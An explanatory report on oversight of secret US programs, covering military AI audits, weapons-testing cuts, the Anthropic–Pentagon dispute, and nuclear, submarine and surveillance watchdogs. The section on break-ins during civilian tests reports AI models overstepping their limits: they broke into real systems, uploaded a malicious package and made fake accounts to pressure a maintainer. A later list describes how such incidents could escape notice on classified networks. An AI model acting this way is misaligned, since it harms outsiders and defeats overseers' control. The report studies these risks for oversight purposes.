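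In February 2026 the House voted 264 to 133 for the ROTOR Act, short of the two-thirds majority needed under the fast-track procedure. The Pentagon had withdrawn its support the day before, citing costs and operational security, and House committee leaders preferred their own bill, the ALERT Act. The episode shows how hard it can be to narrow a security exemption even after a deadly accident, though the disagreement was also about the cost of equipping civilian aircraft.

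### The limits of accident histories

These cases are famous because something went wrong. Few people write books about secret programs that operate safely, such as the Navy's submarine safety program. But governments may still be hiding some of the worst failures. The known cases could make secret programs look either more or less dangerous than they are.

Several cases are also old, partly because declassification is slow. Civilian factories and hospitals were more dangerous in the 1940s and 1950s too, so it would be unfair to compare Hanford in 1949 with a chemical plant today.

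The other major problem is that there is no public count of how often crews moved, loaded or repaired nuclear weapons, so the incidents can't be expressed as a rate. A thousand incidents would be an appalling record if there were 10,000 operations, but a fairly good one if there were 100 million. The near-miss figures at Reagan National are useful because the NTSB did know how many planes had taken off and landed.

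A lack of disasters can also mislead people. In the late 1960s, safety officials set a goal of keeping the risk of an accidental nuclear detonation to no more than one in a million per year for the whole arsenal. When Sandia's experts later found that they could not show how unsafe some weapons were, senior officials decided that more studies were acceptable because no accidental detonation had occurred. But even if the true risk had been 5% per year, there would have been about a 21% chance of going 30 years without a detonation (0.95^30), so 30 years without one could not show that the risk was anywhere near one in a million.

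Civilian companies also withhold safety information. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two employees had deceived the FAA about flight control software involved in two 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people. Safety information can also fail to reach the people who need it without anyone deliberately concealing it. Boeing studied the heating of a fuel tank in 1980, and a fuel tank explosion destroyed TWA Flight 800 in 1996. According to GAO's *Transportation Safety* (1999), the crash investigators did not receive the study until June 1999, although Boeing had by then told Air Force officials about it.

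Boeing's deception about the 737 MAX came out much faster than the secrets of Goldsboro or Hanford, but civilian secrets can last just as long. In 1935 asbestos industry executives exchanged letters about keeping the dangers of asbestos out of the press. The letters became public only in the 1970s, because people suing the companies could demand internal documents. In a similar lawsuit against the armed forces, the government could try to block the demand by invoking the privilege it won in *Reynolds*.

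## What audits show about oversight of military AI

Accident histories tend to reach the public decades late. Auditors can examine a program while it is still running, and those with the right clearances can examine programs that the public can't. Audits are therefore the best available test of whether exempt AI gets less oversight of every kind or only less publicity.

### What auditors can see and publish

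GAO, which works for Congress, has a legal right to the Defense Department's records. If the department takes too long to provide a record, the head of GAO can formally demand it in writing, and the department then has 20 days to respond. The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of DoD Processes and Procedures for Addressing Information Requests* (2025) examined how well this works. Between October 2021 and August 2024, GAO had 741 audits and similar projects involving the department, and its staff named only five in which they had serious trouble getting information.

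The problems arose mostly in the most secret work. The inspector general reviewed three of the five cases, which concerned nuclear weapons, the law of war, and new Army and Marine Corps units. GAO had waited between 10 and 23 months for classified documents or operational plans. It kept negotiating and never used its power to formally demand them. A wait that long is tolerable for an audit of nuclear forces, which change slowly, but the military might replace an AI model twice in that time.

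The Pentagon's exemption from OMB's public inventory hides many military AI activities from the public, but GAO, which audits for Congress, can still see them. For *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), GAO chose its civilian examples mainly from public inventories and its Pentagon examples from a classified list of more than 200 AI activities. It published its general conclusions without the list.

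GAO mostly reviews documents and interviews officials, which is not the same as testing a program's model. The DoD Inspector General's 2024 evaluation of the Pentagon's AI office covered only its strategy and policy work, though the inspector general said it would consider a later evaluation of how the office buys and develops AI products. The earlier joint review of NSA's AI by two inspectors general seems to have gone deeper, but most of it is secret.

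### The responsible-AI office

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) leads the department's AI work. Its Responsible AI Division is supposed to make systems trustworthy through testing and monitoring, and to remove policy barriers that slow adoption. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released on October 14, 2026, the CDAO writes the guidance, while the armed services and defense agencies must carry it out.

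The division has few people to do this. A 2023 memo authorized ten positions, including an AI ethicist, but the division had filled only three by February 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), which summarizes GAO's findings. CDAO officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the others during a restructuring. Even ten people would be a small staff for a department that had reported 378 AI uses by then. Officials said the true number was probably higher, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

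In April 2026, 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's responsible-AI plan were still unfinished, a poor result for a plan from 2022. One of the first tasks the department completed was getting its components to appoint or hire people to lead the rest.

Coordination also lapsed when the Responsible AI Working Council, where the services are supposed to solve shared problems, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials blamed competing work, including a toolkit for generative AI. Officials from four components told GAO that during the gap they had run into problems the council could have helped with. The council has resumed meeting but has no charter defining roles or how often it should meet, and GAO warned that meetings could lapse again.

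GAO also surveyed ten military components in the summer of 2025, asking each about one AI use. EconoTimes gives some of the answers:

- Four respondents said that none of the requirements for their system matched the department's responsible-AI principles.
- Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's output after deployment. The other seven said someone would.
- Six said their offices had identified operational risks, and four said they had not.

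The components' answers were self-reported, and GAO cautioned that ten cases can't represent the whole department. Still, "don't know" is a worrying answer about monitoring from someone who works on the system. Bot Mutiny notes a written response in which the Marine Corps reported that the responsible-AI tools were not available on its classified systems. This is especially relevant to exemptions because secrecy affected the safety work itself, not just who could read about it.

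The Pentagon agreed with GAO's two recommendations, to give the council a charter and to address the division's staffing. In August 2025 the department moved the CDAO from the deputy secretary's direct supervision to the research and engineering branch. Some analysts feared that this would sideline the office, but Andrew Mapes, a senior CDAO official, said in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the change had let it move much faster. The office could be delivering AI more effectively even if its oversight has weakened.

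GAO's study of AI purchases applied the same questions to the Defense Department and three civilian agencies. The civilian agencies were Homeland Security, Veterans Affairs and the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the government. None of the four was systematically collecting lessons from buying AI, and all four agreed to start. On this point the Defense Department, the exempt agency, was no worse than the others. The VA's chat tools had also not gone through its safeguards, and a security exemption was not the reason. The audits so far provide much stronger evidence that oversight of military AI is weak than that it is weaker than civilian oversight.

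Agencies do not always fix the problems auditors find. In July 2026 the Defense Department had 1,567 open GAO recommendations, 53 of which GAO considered a priority, according to Legis1. Because the department is so large, its pace in acting on recommendations is more informative than the total. It had carried out 17 of the 79 priority recommendations on the previous year's list. Two sets of earlier recommendations on AI, about coordination and the workforce, were still open in May 2026, and GAO suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to act on them.

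### The weapons-testing office

The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) is the Pentagon's closest equivalent to an independent safety tester. The armed services run the tests, but DOT&E oversees them and reports its own conclusions to the defense secretary and Congress. In operational tests, ordinary troops use a weapon under realistic conditions. In live-fire tests, testers shoot at the weapon to see how well it survives, or fire its munitions to see how much damage they do. Congress created the office in 1983, after scandals over weapons such as the M16 rifle, which had jammed in Vietnam.

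DOT&E comes close to being a cleared overseer, but its director works for the defense secretary. In May 2025 Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilian and 15 military positions, and to end its contractor support within seven days. His memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), said a review had found redundant functions that the law did not require and that slowed weapons delivery. It said the changes would save more than $300 million a year.

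The office had 126 authorized civilian positions before the order, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). By January 2026 the number of authorized positions had recovered to 45. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) shows that the recovery was uneven. The cybersecurity assessment program had nine of its original ten positions, while the land warfare group had five of its 19.

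The number of weapons programs the office oversees also fell, from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. The cuts do not explain the entire drop, because some programs had finished testing and others had merged or ended. The workload for each authorized civilian position still grew, from about two programs before the order to almost six just after it. With 45 positions, the figure is just under four, not counting military staff or contractors.

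Staff told GAO that they had to cover more programs, or programs in areas they knew little about, with particular gaps in electronic warfare. They thought this made it more likely that troops would receive weapons with undocumented faults. GAO also found that the office had lost some of its secure workspace, which made it harder to oversee classified programs, and that its staff could not use a contractor's database of test results for about two months.

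Fast-track programs are a particular concern for AI because software developers want to deliver quickly. The Pentagon's "middle tier" route lets the services skip some of the usual steps to field new technology sooner. In February 2026, DOT&E's oversight list included only 15 of roughly 110 such programs, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Staff warned that the services could use the route to avoid tests that the law would otherwise require.

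That leaves about 86% of the fast-track programs off the list, but the services have their own testers, and many of these programs may not involve AI at all. There is no published figure for how many of them the office oversaw before the cuts, so the effect of the cuts is hard to judge. The law does not explicitly require DOT&E to oversee fast-track programs, or classified ones outside the largest weapons programs, and GAO asked Congress to consider whether it should.

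The best defense of the reorganization is that delay also kills people, because troops who wait an extra year for a drone defense system may die in attacks it could have stopped. Hegseth acknowledged the trade-off in November 2025, saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." GAO acknowledged that the changes had streamlined some processes and did not identify a faulty weapon that had reached troops because of them.

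The Pentagon has not shown that independent testing slowed it down, much as it could not show in 2008 that environmental rules made its forces less ready. It gave GAO only technical comments on the report. Congress had ordered DOT&E to explain within 60 days how the reorganization affected testing, but the office had not done so by May 2026. Robert Behler, who ran the office during Trump's first term, said the cuts would keep it from meeting its legal obligations, CBS News reported.

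The episode weakens the argument that an overseer with security clearance is enough. DOT&E had expertise, access to secrets and a mandate from Congress, but the secretary it reports to removed most of its staff with a two-page memo. However, another overseer, GAO, examined the damage and published its findings within about a year.

### Test reports go offline

For about 25 years the office had also put its unclassified annual reports on its website, where anyone could read which weapons were unreliable. By July 31, 2026, the links were gone. According to Babel's *Pentagon closes access to weapons test reports*, which cites Bloomberg, director Amy Henninger had the reports moved to a network for people with a military access card because other countries could use AI to find American vulnerabilities in them.

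This argument is a serious one, because the order on classification already recognizes that harmless facts can become sensitive in combination, and a language model can combine 25 years of reports in minutes. But the reports had been public the whole time, so any competent intelligence service would have copies, and the removal probably inconvenienced journalists and congressional staff more than it did China. According to POGO, which posted its own copies, the files were still on the website on August 17 for anyone who knew the address.

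Being careful about future reports would make more sense, but the law limits how much the office can withhold. If its annual report to Congress is classified or controlled, the director must also give Congress an unrestricted version. In a letter to Hegseth, the Office of Senator Warren (2026) and other lawmakers argued that Congress always meant the public to have these versions, and asked him to restore them. The text they quote requires the office to send Congress an unrestricted report but not to post it online, though Congress could publish it.

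### How well military AI works

The public has surprisingly little information about how often military AI makes mistakes. Most of the figures come from officers' remarks or interviews, not from official test reports, and several are old by the standards of AI:

- In December 2021 an Air Force general, Daniel Simpson, described an experimental program for recognizing missiles. It did well on images like those in its training data. On images from a different angle it was right only about 25% of the time, although it rated its own confidence at 90%.
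- In February 2024 Bloomberg reported that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps was getting about 60% accuracy when it used Maven, the Pentagon's main system for finding targets in images, to identify objects such as tanks. Human analysts managed 84%. Maven's accuracy could fall below 30% in snow.
- In April 2024 Israeli intelligence officers told *+972 Magazine* that Lavender, one of the systems used in Gaza, wrongly marked people as militants about 10% of the time. It had reportedly marked as many as 37,000 people, so that rate would mean about 3,700 mistakes. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said the system was a database for cross-checking intelligence.

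Older automated weapons have killed people by misidentifying targets. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery mistook a British Tornado jet for an incoming missile and shot it down, killing both crew members. Ten days later another Patriot missile killed a US Navy pilot. The Patriot did not use modern machine learning, but its operators faced the familiar problem of having seconds to decide whether to trust a computer's classification. When an accident involves an ally, a second government can release the facts, as Britain did when it published its own investigation in 2004.

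A single accuracy figure can also obscure how often a system raises false alarms. Suppose drones photograph 1,050 vehicles, of which 50 are tanks, and a model finds 60% of the tanks, or 30. If it also mistakes 5% of the other 1,000 vehicles for tanks, 50 of its 80 alerts are false. Commanders and anyone judging the danger to civilians need both the detection rate and the false alarm rate.

These findings don't show that the military should avoid AI. Maven was less accurate than a person but could look at far more images, and its software has been updated for years since. The general chose to discuss the 25% result as a lesson for others, which is further evidence that agencies can safely publish overall scores.

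### The Anthropic dispute

If auditors are slow and testers are short of staff, a company that supplies a model might act as a check by forbidding dangerous uses. The Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic tested this idea. Anthropic's Claude models were already running on classified networks, but the company would not permit their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that attack without human involvement.

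The Pentagon wanted permission for every lawful use. According to GAO, its January 2026 AI strategy called for models free from company policies "that may limit lawful military applications." Officials said they did not intend to do either of the things Anthropic was worried about, and that a private company should not have a veto over military operations. The objection to a veto has merit, because Anthropic is unelected and a commander can't renegotiate a contract during a battle.

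Anthropic refused to drop its limits. On February 27, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth said he would label the company a supply chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers that an enemy might use for sabotage. The same day, OpenAI announced an agreement to provide models for classified networks and said the agreement included its own safeguards.

Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures before her, finding that they were probably retaliation for the company's public criticism. In April, a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation made under another law. In the latest reported step, Anthropic petitioned all the judges of that court on October 13, 2026, to rehear its challenge, according to Bot Mutiny. Companies file such petitions after a smaller panel of judges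 has ruled against them.

Whatever the courts decide, the dispute suggests that suppliers are a weak check. A company can refuse to sell, but the government can turn to a competitor and can also punish the company, and other suppliers will notice. NSPM-11 has since added to the pressure by ordering an end to contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies.

A supplier may not be able to tell whether the customer is following the rules, either. Anthropic said during the lawsuit that it had no way to change or shut off a model already running inside the military's systems. The customer had promised to follow Anthropic's usage limits, but no inspector enforced them. Suppliers can also make oversight harder. The Air Force told GAO that because companies' models were proprietary, it could not see enough of their data and algorithms.

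Contract terms for classified AI are usually obscure, but Anthropic's refusal made two of them a national controversy. In Pozen's terms, the refusal made a secret shallower, though it did not produce a test result or an incident report.

### Break-ins during civilian tests

Civilian models also had alarming failures in 2026. Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had left the tests connected to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had dismissed evidence that their surroundings were real. Meta and Google confirmed similar intrusions, and OpenAI's models had broken into another company's servers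 in July.

That month, during testing by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute said no harm resulted. It then replayed the scenario and found that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often.

These disclosures show that civilian developers are not especially safe. They also show that disclosure works at least some of the time, partly because the incidents involved outsiders who might have noticed and complained. The companies and the institute published explanations within months, so other developers could check their own tests for the same mistake.

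Would anyone hear about a similar event on a classified network? It would have to get past several obstacles:

1. Someone has to notice. Three of the ten respondents in GAO's survey did not know whether anyone would be monitoring their system's output.
2. The investigators have to recognize that the model caused the problem. Existing security rules would probably lead them to report a break-in, but they might record it as an ordinary intrusion or an operator's mistake.
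3. The report has to travel upward. The officers at Malmstrom showed how a unit can hide a violation from its superiors, although computer logs are harder to alter than a missile's wiring if somebody else keeps a copy.
4. A cleared overseer has to find out. GAO or an inspector general could ask for the records, but there is no known rule that would automatically send them an AI incident report. The Pentagon's proposed AI incident program might change this.
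5. Someone has to decide to tell the public, or leak it.

The damaged system would also belong to the government, so there might be no outside victim to complain. The public would most likely never learn of the incident, and an independent overseer would learn of it only by luck or by asking the right question. The lack of public reports is therefore almost no evidence that such incidents have not happened.

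Isolation has one safety benefit. A classified network is normally cut off from the internet, so a model that escapes its test there has fewer places to go. That protection is weaker for models that help with offensive hacking, because they are meant to reach other people's networks. If one of them attacked the wrong target, the victim might blame a foreign government, and the United States would have a strong reason to keep quiet.

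### Are military systems the riskiest?

Which AI systems are riskiest depends on how risk is defined. An error by a targeting model can kill people within minutes, and very few civilian uses of AI are comparable. Systems that recommend targets or help attack foreign networks are therefore arguably among the most dangerous per decision.

Most exempt systems do neither of these things. The Pentagon's hundreds of AI uses range from automatic target recognition to ordinary office work, and an exemption based on who owns a system covers both. Private companies hold the most capable models. The worst publicly documented cases in 2026 of models acting on their own in ways nobody intended involved civilian models, though that may partly reflect who discloses such cases.

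The military buys many of its models from companies that also supply civilian users, so a tendency that appeared in a civilian test may be present in the copy on a classified network. Military users can learn from published reports of civilian incidents, as long as someone in the military is responsible for reading them and checking the military's own version. If a fault is discovered on a classified network, the company that could fix it for everyone may never learn of it.

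GAO picked its four Pentagon purchases to include a variety of contracts and technologies, and its survey covered one use from each of ten components, so neither sample can show how risk is distributed. Auditors could learn much more about that distribution by drawing a random sample from the classified list and scoring each system on the harm an error could do and the testing it had received.

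## Watchdogs with access to secret programs

GAO examines military AI one audit at a time. A few other bodies have watched secret activities continuously, some of them for decades. Nobody set them up to oversee AI, but they are good evidence of what oversight can achieve when the public cannot watch. Five measures help to compare them:

- access: whether the body can see secret records, places and people
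- independence: whether its leaders answer to the people they oversee
- power to compel: whether it can force an agency to hand over records or stop doing something dangerous
- publication: what it tells the public
- survival: whether it keeps working when powerful people would rather it didn't

A body can do well on most of these and still be vulnerable, as the staff cuts at the Pentagon's weapons-testing office showed.

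### The nuclear weapons safety board

For most of the Cold War, the agencies that ran America's nuclear weapons plants also set the plants' safety rules, with the results at Hanford and Rocky Flats described earlier. In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) because of growing concern about how well the Department of Energy was protecting workers and the public. The department kept both roles, and its presentation *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (Sosson, 2026) describes the energy secretary as both "operator and regulator" of the plants.

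The board has five seats, which the president fills with nuclear safety experts whom the Senate must confirm. It cannot license a plant, fine anyone or order a shutdown. Its main tool is the formal recommendation, which works as follows under the U.S. Code's *Responsibilities of Secretary of Energy*:

1. The board sends the secretary a draft and allows at least 30 days for comments.
2. It sends the final version and publishes it, leaving out anything classified.
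3. The secretary has 45 days to accept or reject it in writing, though the board can allow 45 more. The secretary publishes the answer.
4. If the secretary rejects any of it, the board must reaffirm or revise its advice. The secretary then makes a final decision and gives the reasons to the public and six congressional committees.
5. If the secretary accepts, the department writes a plan and should normally complete it within a year.

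The secretary can therefore reject a recommendation, but not quietly. After the department rejected a 2019 recommendation on the safety of its tritium plant in South Carolina, the board asked for yearly reports on improvements there. (Tritium is a radioactive gas that boosts the power of nuclear weapons.) The board could do this because the U.S. Code's *Powers of Board* makes its reporting requirements "binding upon the Secretary".

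### Two disputes over access

In May 2018 the Department of Energy issued Order 140.1, which limited what its staff could give the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. Officials said the old manual had blurred the line between the department, which is responsible for safety, and the board, which only advises. The board's chairman objected that the department was restricting access to information and claiming to exempt on-site workers from the board's oversight. GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2020) concluded that the order contained restrictions that were not in the law.

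Congress responded in December 2019 by replacing the board's right to "ready access" with "prompt and unfettered access" to whatever the board considers necessary. It also confirmed that the board's mission includes protecting workers. The secretary can now refuse information only to a person who lacks the right clearance or does not need the information for their duties. The board and the secretary must both report refusals to Congress twice a year. The department replaced its order in 2020, and in 2022 the department and the board signed an agreement on how to work together.

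GAO had noticed a weakness in this apparent success for the board. Board officials worried that the department might interpret the second ground for refusal, which concerns what a person needs for their duties, too broadly and withhold information the board had always received.

Something similar happened in 2026. A memorandum of March 10 told the department's field offices not to give the board drafts of safety standards or other internal deliberations. If officials thought a request might exceed the board's authority, they were to hold off and refer it to headquarters. The board's reports to Congress show how quickly things changed:

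| Period | Refusals the board reported |
|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | None, according to DNFSB (2025) |
| July–December 2025 | No formal refusals, but delays, according to DNFSB (2026) |
| January–June 2026 | Eight explicit refusals, plus many overdue requests |

The 2026 figures come from the July report to Congress, in which DNFSB (2026) called its access problems "the most significant in its history." The board had to abandon some safety reviews. One concerned the electrical testers that workers use on nuclear weapons at the Pantex plant in Texas, where a stray current could be very dangerous. The department supported two meetings on the testers, then paused its help to consider whether the board had the authority to conduct the review.

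The department had approved permanent exemptions from basic nuclear safety requirements for two projects at Pantex. When the board asked for the technical reviews behind them, officials again refused, saying the reviews were "intended strictly for internal purposes." As a result, independent experts with the right clearances could not check whether the exemptions were justified.

The department has some reasonable arguments. In the March memorandum, which DNFSB (2026) attached to a letter of complaint, officials point out that the board has no authority over the safety of the weapons themselves or over the non-nuclear buildings on these sites. They also want to protect confidential advice to the secretary and the president. But the law lets the board see the weapons information it needs to do its job, and lets the board decide what it needs. The 2019 amendments also forbid the board to publish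 deliberative information, a rule that would serve little purpose if the board had no right to see such information.

The board has no easy way to win this argument. It can issue subpoenas, but courts may be reluctant to settle a dispute between two parts of the executive branch. Its binding reporting requirements have not helped much either, because the secretary missed several deadlines and did not answer the letter of complaint by the date the board set.

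### A board with one member

The board has also been losing members. According to the DNFSB Office of the Inspector General (2025), it lost its quorum of three in January 2025, when its chair retired, and it had not had all five members since before the pandemic. A second member left in October 2025. Nuclear News' *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum* (2025) reported that this left only Patricia Lee, whose term ends in October 2027.

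One cause was the same law that had secured the board's access. GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025) explains that the 2019 act stopped most members from staying on after their terms expired, so a seat now becomes vacant if the president does not nominate a successor. The problem predates the current administration. DNFSB's *Press Releases* record that the board also lost its quorum in October 2023, under President Biden.

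The staff can keep working for a while. In October 2025 the board still sent the department a report on the plutonium facility at Los Alamos, according to *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk* (Shetty, 2025). But by January 2026 the board had gone a year without a quorum, so it can no longer issue formal recommendations, The Spokesman-Review reported. The secretary does not have to respond publicly to anything less formal.

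The public has lost information too. In July 2026 the board stopped posting its weekly and monthly site reports while it worked with the department on a review of sensitive documents, according to Exchange Monitor's *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops*. One of the last reports posted, DNFSB's *Nevada National Security Site (NNSS) Cognizant Engineer Report for April 2026* (2026), mentioned a "recent trend" of refusals by the department's Nevada office. Neugeboren's *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (2026) covered the same dispute in November, describing the board's complaint that it could not get schedules of highly hazardous activities.

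The White House doesn't seem to be trying to abolish the board. It requested $45 million for the board in fiscal 2027, slightly more than Congress provided the year before. But it had announced no nominations by July, and in November the Arms Control Association's *The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight* (2026) still criticized the empty seats.

The board's loss of access is badly timed because the department is increasing weapons production while rewriting its safety rules. In August 2026, the department revised 46 directives and canceled four under an initiative called Project Velocity. It says this replaces procedural compliance with accountability for performance. A November letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) raises the concern that the initiative eliminates standardized reporting of incidents and injuries. If so, it will be harder to tell whether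 the changes make the plants more dangerous. Nobody has publicly linked an accident to the board's loss of access, but it would be hard to do so this soon.

### Reactors at sea

The board has never had authority over the reactors that power Navy submarines and aircraft carriers because, as GAO notes, the law's definition of a defense nuclear facility leaves out naval propulsion. Yet the naval program has a much better reputation for safety than the weapons plants.

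The program's headquarters, Naval Reactors, belongs to both the Navy and the Department of Energy. Admiral Hyman Rickover built it up from the late 1940s. It is responsible for the reactors from design to disposal, and it selects and trains the people who run them. Its director serves for eight years, far longer than most officers stay in one job, so the director is still in office when the consequences of a bad decision appear.

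Rickover made many enemies in the Navy and kept his job running Naval Reactors largely because Congress supported him. When the Reagan administration pushed him out in 1982, the president signed an order that preserved the office's powers, and Congress later made the arrangement permanent.

The Navy says that its reactors have run for more than 7,000 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year) without a reactor accident. That record is outstanding, but it doesn't quite prove that the Navy does better than civilian operators. Commercial reactors around the world have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, and five reactors have melted down, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. At that rate, 7,000 reactor-years would produce 1.75 meltdowns on average, with about a 17% chance of none (e^−1.75). Naval reactors are also smaller and spend much of their time at low power, so they may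 be easier to run safely.

Military discipline and secrecy alone don't explain the record. The Army had a reactor program in the same period, and in January 1961 its small SL-1 reactor in Idaho exploded, killing the three operators. Its design allowed someone to start a runaway reaction by lifting a single control rod too far. The accident shows that a military reactor program without an office like Rickover's could go badly wrong, though one accident can't establish that the Army's whole approach was worse.

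Outsiders have some access to the Navy's reactor program. Congressional auditors examined its laboratories and land-based reactors and reported in 1991 that they had found no significant deficiencies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the civilian regulator, advises on new designs but does not license them. The program also publishes yearly figures on workers' radiation exposure. The public cannot see the designs or most operating records, but it has some evidence beyond the Navy's own assurances.

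### The loss of the Thresher

On April 10, 1963, the submarine USS *Thresher* sank during a deep-diving test off New England, killing all 129 people on board. A Navy court of inquiry thought the most likely cause was a leak from a pipe joint in the engine room. In the court's account, seawater damaged electrical equipment, the reactor shut down, and ice blocked the air lines used to empty the ballast tanks, so the submarine could not surface. Some later analysts think an electrical failure came first.

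The Navy had been warned about *Thresher*'s pipe joints. The submarine had about 3,000 brazed joints, in which a softer metal holds the pieces together. While it was in the shipyard, workers tested 145 of them with ultrasound and found that about 14% of those were below standard. If the sample was typical, roughly 400 of the untested joints were also bad. Testing them all would have delayed the submarine, and it went to sea without the tests.

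Within months the Navy started SUBSAFE, a program meant only to keep water out of submarines and make sure they can surface if it gets in. The program covers the hull, the pipes exposed to the sea and the equipment needed to recover from flooding. It has two main features.

The first is a separation of powers. A program manager controls a submarine's budget and schedule, but can choose only among options that the Navy's engineers have approved. If a valve does not meet the standard, only the engineers can accept it, even if rejecting it would delay the submarine by a month. A separate safety office audits whether everyone has followed the rules.

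The second is a strict rule about evidence. Before a submarine can go to sea and dive, the Navy requires "objective quality evidence," meaning records of measurements, tests or observations that someone else can verify. An experienced welder's assurance that a joint is good doesn't count. If the record for a part is missing, the Navy does not certify the part, even if it is probably fine. Workers who later open a certified system must document the work and restore the certification.

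In 2003 Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan told Congress that the Navy had lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, and only one since, USS *Scorpion*, which sank in 1968 with 99 people on board. The Navy has never lost a SUBSAFE-certified submarine. *Scorpion* was not certified because the Navy had postponed the necessary work and limited its diving depth instead. The cause of its loss is still unknown, and Sullivan thought SUBSAFE would not have prevented it.

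### What else could explain the submarine record?

Naval Reactors and SUBSAFE are the strongest evidence that a secret program can be safe without public disclosure. The Navy kept most of the *Thresher* inquiry secret until a retired submarine captain, James Bryant, sued under FOIA and a judge ordered its release in 2020. By then SUBSAFE had been running for more than half a century, and the engineers who needed to learn from the accident had done so while most of the inquiry was still secret.

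Comparing 16 losses with one overstates the improvement, however, because the earlier period includes primitive submarines and accidents during two world wars. A fairer comparison starts at the end of World War II. In the next 17.6 years the Navy lost three submarines at sea: *Cochino* after battery explosions in 1949, *Stickleback* after a collision in 1958, and *Thresher*. In the 63.6 years since, it has lost one.

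If the yearly risk had never changed, the chance of three or more of the four losses falling in the earlier period would have been about 3%. But the Navy started SUBSAFE because of *Thresher*, so counting that loss biases the comparison toward showing an improvement. Without it, the chance of at least two of the remaining three losses falling in the earlier period is about 12%. This is some evidence of an improvement, but there are too few losses to be sure of one, let alone of its cause.

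Several other things changed at about the same time. Nuclear submarines replaced diesel ones, whose batteries could give off explosive hydrogen. Shipyards got better at welding, and the fleet eventually shrank. Britain has never lost a nuclear submarine either, which might mean that any rich, careful navy can avoid such losses. But the British had American technology and could also learn from *Thresher*.

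The Soviet Union is the most useful comparison because its submarines were at least as secret as American ones. It lost several nuclear submarines, including *K-8* in 1970 and *Komsomolets* in 1989, and Russia lost *Kursk* in 2000 with all 118 people on board. Secrecy does not make submarines safe. Openness is no guarantee of safety either, since NASA operated the space shuttle in public and lost two shuttles. The board that investigated the second loss in 2003 cited Naval Reactors and SUBSAFE as examples for NASA to learn from.

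Rules that require evidence also depend on that evidence being honest. In 2007 the Navy found that sailors on USS *Hampton* had skipped checks of the reactor's cooling water and filled in the records afterward. A routine examination caught them fairly quickly. In a much worse case, Elaine Thomas, a metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, faked strength and toughness tests on steel castings for submarine hulls from 1985 to 2017. She pleaded guilty in 2021 to fraud involving at least 240 batches of steel. No submarine is known to have failed because of the fraud, perhaps partly because the Navy builds in large safety margins. But SUBSAFE's auditors missed it for about 30 years, and a record of no losses could not have revealed it.

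### The surveillance board

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) reviews counterterrorism programs for their effects on privacy and civil liberties. The board was originally part of the White House, which heavily edited its first report to Congress. One member, Lanny Davis, resigned in protest in 2007. Congress made the board an independent agency that year, but it did not get a full-time chair until May 2013. The independent board has five members, who can see classified information.

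The next month, newspapers began publishing documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. The documents revealed that the NSA was collecting records of most Americans' phone calls, which showed who called whom, when and for how long. The government defended the program as essential. The board could test that claim because its members could read the secret case files.

In its January 2014 report, the board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the phone records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. A majority of three also concluded that the program lacked an adequate legal basis and should end. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015. The board doesn't deserve all the credit, since it investigated only after a leak, and a federal appeals court had also ruled against the program. But outsiders could not check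 the government's claims of success themselves.

The board's second report, in July 2014, was about section 702, a law that lets the government collect foreigners' communications from American companies. The board found the core of the program legal and valuable but had concerns about some parts. It also persuaded the intelligence agencies to declassify more than 100 facts about how the program worked. The agencies also benefited, because praise from a critic who had seen the secrets was more credible than their own assurances.

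PCLOB is weak in other ways. It can only make recommendations, and it needs the attorney general's help to subpoena anyone outside the government. It also depends on presidents to fill its seats, and had no quorum from early 2017 until October 2018. In January 2025 President Trump removed its three Democratic members, leaving one Republican. Without a quorum, the board could not start new investigations or issue formal reports, although its staff could continue existing work.

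Two of the three sued. A federal judge ruled in May 2025 that the president had removed them illegally, but an appeals court suspended the ruling in July, which kept them out of office. The law that set up the board does not explicitly say when a president may remove a member, an omission that did not matter much before these removals.

### Britain's surveillance judge

The UK's Investigatory Powers Commissioner oversees the use of surveillance powers by the intelligence agencies, the police and many other public bodies. The commissioner must be a current or former senior judge and serves a three-year term. In most circumstances, the prime minister cannot remove the commissioner unless both houses of Parliament agree.

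Inspectors at the commissioner's office examine secret records, which agencies are legally required to provide. The office's judges must also approve the most intrusive warrants, such as those for tapping a phone or hacking a computer, after a minister has approved them. If a judge refuses, the minister can appeal to the commissioner, whose decision is final. In an emergency, an agency can use a warrant before a judge approves it, but a judge must review it within three working days.

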